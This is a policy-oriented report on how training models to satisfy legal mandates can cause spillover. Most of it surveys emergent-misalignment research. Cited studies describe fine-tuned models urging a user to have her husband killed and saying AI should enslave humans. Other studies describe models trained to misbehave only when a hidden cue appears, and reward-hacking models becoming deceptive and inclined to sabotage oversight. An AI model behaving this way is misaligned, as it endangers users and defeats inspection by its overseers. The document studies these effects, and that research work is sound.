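# Unintended side effects of training AI models to satisfy legal mandates on their behavior

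## What a legal mandate on AI behavior asks for and how training carries it out

A behavior mandate is a law, regulation or government contract term that requires an AI model to show or avoid a stated behavior. China has required generative AI services open to the public to uphold state values since August 2023. US federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, one of which is political neutrality. A European ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect this month. A developer can meet such a rule by training its model further, but training aimed at one behavior can also change others that legislators did not intend to change, a side effect researchers call spillover.

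Training to satisfy a Chinese legal mandate may have made a model write less secure code. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) concerns political content, not software security. The US security company CrowdStrike, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which could not examine DeepSeek's training, suggested that training for Article 4 might have taught the model to link words like "Tibet" with something bad.

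### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, training lowers the average of −log p over trillions of tokens. At this stage, the developer shapes the model's opinions only by choosing the text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions.

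Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards to change how it behaves. The simplest version uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on selected examples that each pair a request with the answer the developer wants. Fine-tuning can work with few examples. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen 24 traits, from honesty to power-seeking, one at a time, with 50 example answers per trait. A single pass through those 50 usually shifted a Qwen model with nine billion weights.

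In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. Hunter and colleagues used a language model with a written scoring guide. Their training method, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Each training step used ten prompts with eight answers each, for at most 15 steps, so the model wrote no more than 1,200 answers for each trait. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including a tone or length unrelated to the desired behavior.

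These are small laboratory versions of commercial training, which combines many aims and uses far more data. Hunter and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. But the small versions use the same kinds of steps, and they let researchers see the effect of training for one aim on its own.

### Weights, prompts and filters

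Training is only one way to change what users see. A developer can also write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message, or add an output filter, a separate program that reads each answer and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Neither changes the model's weights, so removing the prompt restores the model's original behavior. A filter can block answers it shouldn't, but it doesn't change the ones it lets through.

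A model has no separate set of weights for politics. The weights that help it finish a sentence about tariffs also help it write a function that stores passwords, so fine-tuning it on answers about tariffs will also affect how it writes that function. Hunter and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The added weights are still active on every request, whatever its subject.

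Prompts can have side effects too. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports that giving models a persona changed personality traits other than the one the researchers were targeting, in patterns that differed between models. Hunter and colleagues also count such shifts as spillover. Limiting the word to changes caused by training suits the legal question better, because a change in the weights stays with every copy of the model and shows up only if somebody tests for it, whereas anyone can read, edit or remove a prompt.

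Training also tends to change a model's behavior more than prompting does. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 politically slanted answers about economics, and separately put five of the same question-and-answer pairs into the original model's prompt. Both methods shifted the model's answers on unrelated topics in the same direction, but the prompt shifted them by only a fraction as much. A trained change can also be hard to override with a prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model to refuse in a supportive way. The resulting model behaved almost identically whichever prompt it received, and it applied its template for people in crisis too broadly.

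### Four kinds of mandate

**Political neutrality.** Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to procure only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

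The White House budget office (OMB) restated both principles in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which dropped the words "such as DEI" but kept the word "intentionally". A political lean that arose as a by-product of other training would therefore seem to fall outside the ban on intentionally encoding judgments, while still breaching the requirement that the model be neutral. The president's first example in making the case for the order also describes a side effect of training. By his account, an image model changed the race or sex of historical figures because its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy.

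Article 4(1) of the Chinese measures requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also bars their services from producing content that the law forbids, from incitement to subversion and separatism to obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Other clauses of Article 4 call for measures against discrimination and for more accurate and reliable output. The same model has to satisfy every clause, so a provider that trained hard for the first and made the model less accurate as a result would have a legal problem under another.

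The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, comes close to ordering chatbots to refuse a category of request, though no major law does so explicitly. Its new Article 5 provisions, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide to the *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

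A system built to produce the prohibited output is illegal outright. A general-purpose system is illegal if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. In practice, so any capable image generator has to refuse requests for it. The regulation does not prohibit medical simulations, clothing try-on apps, cartoonish nudes, or anything to which the person shown has properly consented. A model that refused those would be over-refusing, which means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

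**Erasure and copyright removal.** Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) lets people require an organization to erase their personal data without undue delay on listed grounds, such as withdrawn consent. The regulation has no provision on data that a model's weights have absorbed. In a copyright case, a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. The judges held that a model's memorization of song lyrics is an act of reproduction under copyright law, and so is delivering the lyrics to a user who prompts for them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court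 Munich I)*.

Here the law requires that something be absent from a model. Developers' technique for removing it after training is unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set.

### Target, spillover and two other ways to fail

The target behavior is the behavior that a mandate or a training run is meant to change. Spillover is a change in any other behavior caused by training toward the target. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda, a limit a public agency might want on a civics assistant. Refusal of those requests, the target behavior, rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Spillover appeared on XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill"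 a computer process. Refusal of those questions rose from 2% to 74%, though the intended policy was to refuse only the manipulative requests.

Some of the spillover in that experiment was good. The share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14% on three general safety tests that had no special connection to politics. The definition is deliberately neutral because a change nobody asked for may be welcome, harmful or both, depending on who is using the model.

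Hunter and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. For a target trait A and some other trait B,

spillover from A to B = (score on B after training toward A) − (score on B before).

A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows trait B. The researchers convert the ratings to log-odds, so that a move from 95 to 99 counts for more than a move from 50 to 54, then average over at least 100 test questions and divide by the spread of the scores. Repeating this for every pair of the 24 traits gives a grid, with the effects on targeted traits on the diagonal and the spillover onto other traits everywhere else.

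Two other failures can look like spillover from the outside. The first arises when a mandate's wording is open to interpretation. Fine-tuning needs examples and reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, so someone has to turn the legal phrase into one or the other. Hunter and colleagues did this for each trait with a scoring guide and pairs of sample answers, one showing the trait strongly and one weakly. The US order and memorandum contain nothing comparable for "neutral", and M-26-04 sets no pass mark. Even if training had no side effects, two vendors could write different guides in good faith, train successfully on each, and deliver models that answer a question about abortion quite differently.

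The other failure is that the model does not learn the intended trait. In 24 of the 240 attempts that Hunter and colleagues made, using either prompts or training, the intended trait barely changed, and they left those attempts out of the spillover analysis. The larger of their models, Nvidia's Nemotron with 120 billion weights, showed no measurable change after one pass through the 50 examples and needed three. *The Illusion of Debiasing* divides the change in each unintended trait by the change in the intended one, because otherwise a weak intervention would seem to have few side effects simply because it changed little overall.

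A regulator who tests only the target behavior will catch a model that has not learned it but cannot catch spillover into other behavior. The López-Ávila model, for example, would look like a success to an inspector who checked only whether it refused propaganda requests.

### The developer picks the method

Legal mandates on AI behavior seldom specify whether developers must change a model's weights to comply. Executive Order 14319 directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to "avoid over-prescription" and give vendors latitude, and it lets them disclose ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt. OMB's memorandum allows agencies to ask vendors to document training steps, system prompts and content filters, with no preference among them. The preamble to the EU regulation lists data cleaning, "refusal training", prompt design, output controls and filtering as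 possible safeguards. The closest to an exception is Article 14 of the Chinese measures, which requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, and make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training".

Developers have several reasons to build limits into a model itself, even though prompts and filters carry less risk of spillover. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the original company's filters, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, so a company that releases its weights and wants a limit to last has to build it into the model. Under the EU text, safeguards should hold up against foreseeable circumvention, and users may be able to talk a model out of following a prompt. The law firm CMS, in *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), distinguishes the Munich ruling's holding on lyrics in a model's output from its holding on lyrics stored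 in the parameters (weights). A filter addresses only the first. To comply with the second, a developer that wants to keep serving the model from Germany has to get a license, retrain without the lyrics, or attempt unlearning.

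## Experiments in which one trained flaw spreads: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or deceptive behavior that appears after fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of flawed output. CrowdStrike offered it as a possible explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues named it in a February 2025 preprint and published a fuller study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained models to write insecure code, and the resulting models praised Nazi ideology and suggested hiring a hitman. Whether lawmakers should worry depends on how closely the flawed training data resemble what a developer would write to satisfy a law.

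### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that consisted only of code with a security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer copies the file and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it. No answer contained a comment or a warning, and the researchers had removed any mention of security from the requests. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on a separate set of test requests.

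They then gave the new model eight open-ended prompts unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and that a user who had had enough of their husband have him killed. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it said in one answer that AI should enslave humans.

GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. By that measure, 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

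Betley and colleagues say they selected the eight prompts rather than drawing them at random, and misalignment was less frequent on another 48 that they had fixed in advance. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of *Nature*'s referees put the rate on those 48 at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied that they had aimed to show that the effect exists, and that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. That is a fair answer, but the 20% figure is still a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet such behavior.

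More capable models showed more emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gave almost none, and the older GPT-3.5 gave very few. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, also became misaligned, though less than the large OpenAI models. Governments can now buy models much more capable than any of these.

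GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers more often when Betley and colleagues told it to answer in JSON, a data format that programmers use, or inside a Python template. The Python template even led models that had seemed unaffected by the plain questions to give misaligned answers.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning of any kind changes a model a little, so the researchers needed to know whether the insecure code caused the misalignment. They trained other models in a very similar way on the same 6,000 requests, but with secure code as the answers. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, so the result cannot be explained by the coding format or by drift, the part of spillover that appears whatever the training target is.

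Another group of models was trained on the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed, Betley and colleagues concluded that the "perceived intent" of the assistant during fine-tuning drives the effect. Referee 1 called this result striking and largely agreed, writing that training seems to pick out the motive that would have produced an output and then strengthen it. Referee 2 thought this attributed too much psychology to the model, and that the mention of a class may just be a strong harmless cue that overrides the generalization.

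Finally, Betley and colleagues tested whether the misalignment came from a loss of refusals by comparing their models with "jailbroken" ones, which had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The jailbroken models did help with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

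A later experiment used no code. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the training data. The resulting 14,927 sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, but contained no false statements or harmful advice. Fine-tuning on them made GPT-4o misaligned, most strongly when a question imitated the format of the number task. Fine-tuning on sequences that GPT-4o had produced with no special instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

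The most awkward result for a regulator is that Betley and colleagues could train models to become misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular cue, such as a specific word. Without the cue the models behaved normally, so they would pass any inspection that left it out.

### The referees' objections

Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" after the first revision, partly about the name. The referee thought the effect did not meet the technical meaning of "emergence" in the study of complex systems, and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The referee also thought "misalignment" was not well defined. The researchers first answered that too many papers already used the term. Later they appealed to a common machine learning definition, which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 roughly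 fits that definition. Still, "narrow-to-wide" would have served lawyers better, because "emergent" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the effect, and a court or legislature would want to argue about whether it was foreseeable.

The referee also doubted that the finding was new, because earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that controls whether it refuses a request. If refusal depends on one direction, a narrow dataset could easily disable it everywhere. But this objection doesn't account for the jailbroken models, which had lost their refusals and did not start volunteering harm.

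A related suggestion was that the models had learned the wrong goal, a known failure called goal misgeneralization. Betley and colleagues replied that they could see no goal in such scattered bad behavior.

The objection that matters most for legal mandates was that no one would fine-tune a production model on insecure code. The researchers replied that flawed data could still enter training through data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a training set, or through synthetic data from a faulty model. They also conceded that the effect is unlikely in most realistic cases, where practitioners curate their data carefully. A developer training a model to comply with a law would normally do the same.

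### Why a narrow flaw would spread

The leading explanation involves a persona, a character that a model seems to infer from its training data and then act out in unrelated situations. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who silently hands over sabotaged code is probably untrustworthy on other subjects too, and pretraining text contains many such people. Training can make bad code more likely by making that sort of character more likely, and the character's other habits then appear as well. In OpenAI's example, a GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance answered a user who needed quick money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

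Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, here 2.1 million. People can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the text that activates it. The researchers measured how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and ranked them by the increase. To find out which ones caused misaligned answers, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing.

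The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is called "toxic persona" because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior, in some cases almost completely. The increase in this one feature also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

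The toxic persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment, however. Several other influential features related to sarcasm and satire. Adding the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while models trained on bad advice produced more of both. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features tied to the ordinary helpful assistant counteract emergent misalignment.

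The persona account says what spreads, but not why training fails to confine the flaw to its own subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tackled that question. A model could learn to give bad answers on the trained topic and nowhere else, or it could learn to be bad in general. Both would fit the training data. To get the narrow version, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which for two sets of next-token probabilities p and q is

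KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move apart. A penalty of this kind, comparing the model in training with the original, makes the total to minimize

loss on the flawed answers + λ × KL divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the price of changing anything else. With the penalty in place, the model learned the narrow flaw.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the general solution with the narrow one. The general solution had the lower loss, so it fitted the flawed data better. It was also more stable when the researchers disturbed it, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This is probably because the model has already learned a general distinction between good and bad behavior from the text it has read, while training has to build the exception "behave badly about this subject only". If that is right,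 a developer who wants a narrow change has to train for narrowness deliberately. Soligo and colleagues also cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, and legislators are unlikely to have done better.

Some later work gives personas a smaller role in explaining emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on bad medical, financial and sports advice and on insecure code. They argue that the spread follows from the training data, because the trained models gave their worst answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to that data. A model that was only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

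They also tested Soligo and colleagues' claim that different bad datasets push a model in the same internal direction. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%.

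This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning swaps in one all-purpose evil character. It is weaker evidence against the looser idea that flawed data strengthen traits the model already associates with such data. Li and colleagues' scoring is also approximate, because their judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.6.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning weakens a model's existing safety alignment without adding anything new. This cannot fully explain the effect, because models without safety training become misaligned too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen base model, which had never had safety training, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version when both had to answer inside a web-app template. Wang and colleagues found that a version of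 GPT-4o with no refusal training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but traces most of the cure to a difference in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the effect is real but much more brittle than earlier work implied, and sensitive to features of the data that have nothing to do with harm.

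### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

In 2025, Anthropic studied emergent misalignment in the coding environments where it trains its own models, which is closer to how companies build commercial models than training on 6,000 bad answers. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models which learned to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task, also became misaligned on unrelated tests. In this setup, the misalignment came from a scoring system with loopholes, without anyone writing harmful answers for the model to copy.

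Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute re-created the experiment with four open models. They gave the models programming problems with automatic tests that could be cheated in three ways. In one version, they described the cheats to the model and told it not to use them. In another, they first trained it on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the cheats. As a baseline, they ran the same training with the cheats blocked.

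The models usually learned to cheat, even when the instructions forbade it, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague but 2.5% on questions from Betley and colleagues. Misalignment in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b increased little in one setting and decreased in another. Wang and colleagues also got uneven results when they rewarded cheating on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

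This laboratory result comes closest to how a mandate might go wrong in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model against an automatic score for neutrality or lawful content. If some answers score well by looking compliant without being so, training will push the model toward them. The experiments don't establish how far this habit would spread beyond the compliance test, and the evidence so far suggests that it varies a great deal from model to model.

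### From insecure code to legal mandates

A behavior mandate can cause emergent misalignment only if the developer complies by training the model, since a filter doesn't change the weights. The training must favor answers of a kind that the model associates with bad character, and the training examples must not contain an innocent reason for them. There must also be enough of these answers, and the rest of the training must not remove the effect.

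A single legal mandate may not introduce enough bad training data to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 and saw misalignment only when at least 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were bad. Further training on a few hundred good examples removed most of it. Commercial training mixes many aims, so one mandate would rarely supply a quarter of the data at any stage. Reward hacking needs far less, however. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that 1% of contaminated examples was enough to teach it, and that reinforcement learning then amplified the behavior and spread it beyond the original task.

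Mandated training may well also leave out the reason for a behavior by default. The law is public, but a question-and-answer pair does not normally mention the statute that shaped the answer. Developers could fix this with little effort through inoculation prompting, which means writing a request for the unwanted behavior into the training prompt, much as the security-class requests did. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, Tan and colleagues (2025) prevented emergent misalignment this way, although the technique sometimes weakened as training went on in Anthropic's own tests. The reason probably has to be in the prompt itself. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

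The weakest premise is that data produced to satisfy a mandate are flawed in the way Betley and colleagues' data were. Their model was trained on answers that amounted to sabotage, which a balanced summary of the abortion debate or a polite refusal to make a fake nude does not. In one of the most direct tests of this point, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers in the same nine areas, from law to car repair, where incorrect answers had made it misaligned. None of the nine sets of correct answers made it misaligned.

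The experiment closest to openly mandated training gave a similar result. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on five written rules, which told it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. The pro-America rule is a fair stand-in for a law on state values, and the model learned to follow it, almost always choosing the American company over a foreign one. None of the three trained versions showed serious emergent misalignment. On one test of harmful actions by AI agents, two versions did somewhat worse than the original model, and the third, whose rules were all based on American interests, did about the same. These results offer limited reassurance, because the rules on honesty and avoiding harm may have offset any damage from the political one.

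A legislature's good intentions don't rule out misalignment, because training responds to what the examples look like and not to why somebody wrote them. Training on the harmless number sequences still made GPT-4o misaligned. Li and colleagues cite similar results from training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Wang and colleagues even saw mild misalignment, along with some incoherence, after a few steps of fine-tuning on benign human-written text. Training on ordinary political answers can also shift a model's views on other topics without making it malicious, as Graham and colleagues found with economics.

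Mandates also differ in what they require. If a rule requires a model to deny a well-documented event, or to present a settled scientific question as open, then the training answers are false, and the model's earlier training data will include many examples of people saying such things dishonestly. Those answers would resemble Wang and colleagues' subtly incorrect advice, which caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly incorrect advice. A rule against refusing certain requests raises a different concern, because *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports emergent misalignment after models were trained to stop refusing in one narrow area. That result is in tension with Betley and colleagues' finding that jailbroken models were harmless when nobody asked for harm.

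None of these experiments used answers that a developer wrote to satisfy an actual statute. On present evidence, a mandate for accurate and balanced answers is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, but one for false or evasive answers could plausibly do so, particularly if those answers make up a large share of the training data and the prompts include no reason for them.

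## Experiments that train for political balance or diversity

Training on balanced, accurate answers is unlikely to make a model malicious, but it can change the model's political leanings. A vendor that fine-tunes a model to meet the US neutrality order would probably write examples about a few contested subjects and test the model on those same subjects. Several experiments since late 2025 have measured how this kind of fine-tuning affects a model's answers on other subjects.

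### Economics lessons that change views on crime

Ideological generalization is a political shift across many topics after fine-tuning on data about one topic. Graham and colleagues, who introduced the term, produced it in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning on only 50 to 200 harmless-looking examples. For their main experiment, they prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers to 200 economics questions. On the question of what to tax, the right-leaning answer emphasizes the investment lost to taxes on capital, the left-leaning one emphasizes how much capital the rich own, and the balanced one weighs efficiency, fairness and the cost of collection. All three are written in dry academic prose that a content moderator would not flag.

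GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, placing each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The researchers measured each shift as the average score after training minus the average score before, so a negative number is a move to the right. The test questions covered ten subjects other than economics, and these are the average shifts on three of them:

| Training data | Criminal justice | Environment | Cultural taste |
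|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| Balanced economics | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

The largest of these shifts covers about a third of the scale. Answers about vacation plans and food choices also shifted, but answers to control questions about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved, so drift alone can't explain the change. Right-trained models also chose "right" over "left" slightly more often when asked which way to turn at a fork, so part of the effect may be word association.

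When asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, and 70% of the time when the question was about Jewish people. The original model never gave an extreme answer. The left-trained model gave one only about 1% of the time, but when a prompt asked for the best case for violent revolution, it argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

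Because GPT-4.1 was judging versions of itself, the researchers also ran tests without a judge. In 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the right-trained model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, and the left-trained model picked it 84% of the time. On 1,506 questions from Pew opinion surveys, right-leaning training nearly erased GPT-4.1's slight tendency to answer more like Democrats than Republicans, while left-leaning training strengthened it.

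### What the balanced answers did

The bottom row of the table matters most for a neutrality mandate. After training on balanced economics answers, GPT-4.1 answered further to the right than before on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that even "balanced" economics has right-coded implications.

The results can also be read as the training doing what the mandate asks. On economics itself, the judge had placed the original model at 0.54, a little left of the midpoint, and the balanced training brought it to 0.50. The spillover would then be a similar correction on other subjects. Choosing between the two readings requires an agreed center, and the only one available here was the judgment of another copy of GPT-4.1.

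A second measurement is more concerning. The researchers wrote 85 prompts, many of them leading, to draw out hard-right views. The original model scored 0.09 for extremity on these, and the version trained on balanced economics scored 0.28, the same as the version trained on right-leaning economics. The balanced version gave no extreme answers to the eight open questions, so it seems to have become easier to lead without acquiring extreme views of its own.

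Tone mattered as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the same balanced answers in the friendly style of an ordinary chat assistant, the shift shrank to 0.04 or less on every subject. In a separate experiment on food safety, they kept the facts accurate and changed only the voice, to that of a wellness magazine. The resulting model was worse at pushing back when users described dangerous health beliefs, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. An inspector who checked this training data for accuracy and balance would have approved it.

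### Diversity advice and ordinary business data

Companies seldom fine-tune a model on essays about tax theory, so the researchers also built datasets that resemble commercial data. One contained 50 pieces of workplace advice written in the voice of a human resources consultant who cares about diversity. In one piece, the consultant warns that requiring five days a week in the office would burden caregivers and disabled employees.

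Training on this set moved GPT-4.1 to the left by an average of 0.15 across unrelated subjects, about 90% of the shift caused by the openly left-leaning economics answers (0.17). The trained model also endorsed "direct action" to disrupt fascist organizing. Another 62 questions on subjects such as pricing and revenue forecasting, with a mild slant in either direction, produced about three-quarters of the effect of the economics essays. A vendor could therefore unwittingly sell an agency a competent personnel assistant that leans left on crime and the environment.

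The usual checks would not catch this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the original GPT-4.1 scored 94.6%, and all but one of the fine-tuned versions scored within a point of that. The exception, trained on deliberately false food-safety advice, scored 16.2 points lower.

### How well the effect holds up

The effect was much weaker in Google's open model Gemma-3, with 12 billion parameters. Right-leaning economics moved it by −0.04 and left-leaning economics by +0.09. The balanced set moved it further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning set did. On the forced-choice test, the right-leaning set had by far the larger effect, so the odd result may be due more to the judge than to the model. These results are a reason to doubt that the GPT-4.1 figures apply to every model, but not that the effect exists.

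When Graham and colleagues diluted each economics set with an equal number of neutral answers about programming and everyday tasks, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and remained significantly left of the original on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's initial lean, since data that oppose that lean lose more of their effect when diluted.

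They also suggest previewing the effects of training by putting a few training examples in the prompt. With the left-leaning data, this preview was accurate on crime, where the prompt moved answers 0.19 to the left and training moved them 0.18. With the right-leaning data, the prompt moved answers on crime slightly to the left (0.11), but training moved them 0.31 to the right, so a vendor relying on the preview would have expected a shift in the wrong direction.

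The researchers chose the test topics by hand, so they could have missed shifts on others. They studied only supervised fine-tuning of models that do not reason step by step before answering. Most of the training sets were also designed to have a consistent slant. A developer with a balanced mandate and a large, varied training set faces less risk of unintended shifts than these experiments suggest.

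### A prediction that failed

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, ran a simpler experiment with messier results. Terry trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name a favorite sports team, one on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 answers naming teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, and registered nine political questions in advance, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

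Both models moved away from the original in much the same way, instead of splitting as predicted. They became more supportive of the Second Amendment, usually a conservative position, and also of abortion rights. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original had answered 9 with near certainty. When Terry asked for explanations, the models often contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. The coastal model explained one answer about abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection."

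The two opposite datasets had nearly the same effect, as drift would produce. Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to state opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, but did not train a third model on neutral one-line answers to check this. Graham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that sports preferences shift political beliefs, which is true, but the shift had no consistent direction.

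Their own music data did shift GPT-4.1 as expected, to the right after training on a hundred answers favoring country music and to the left after a hundred favoring pop and hip-hop. Those answers included reasons and attitudes, such as a wish for children's songs without filthy lyrics. A football team's name gives a model much less to infer a persona from, which may explain why the two experiments had different results, though they also used different models.

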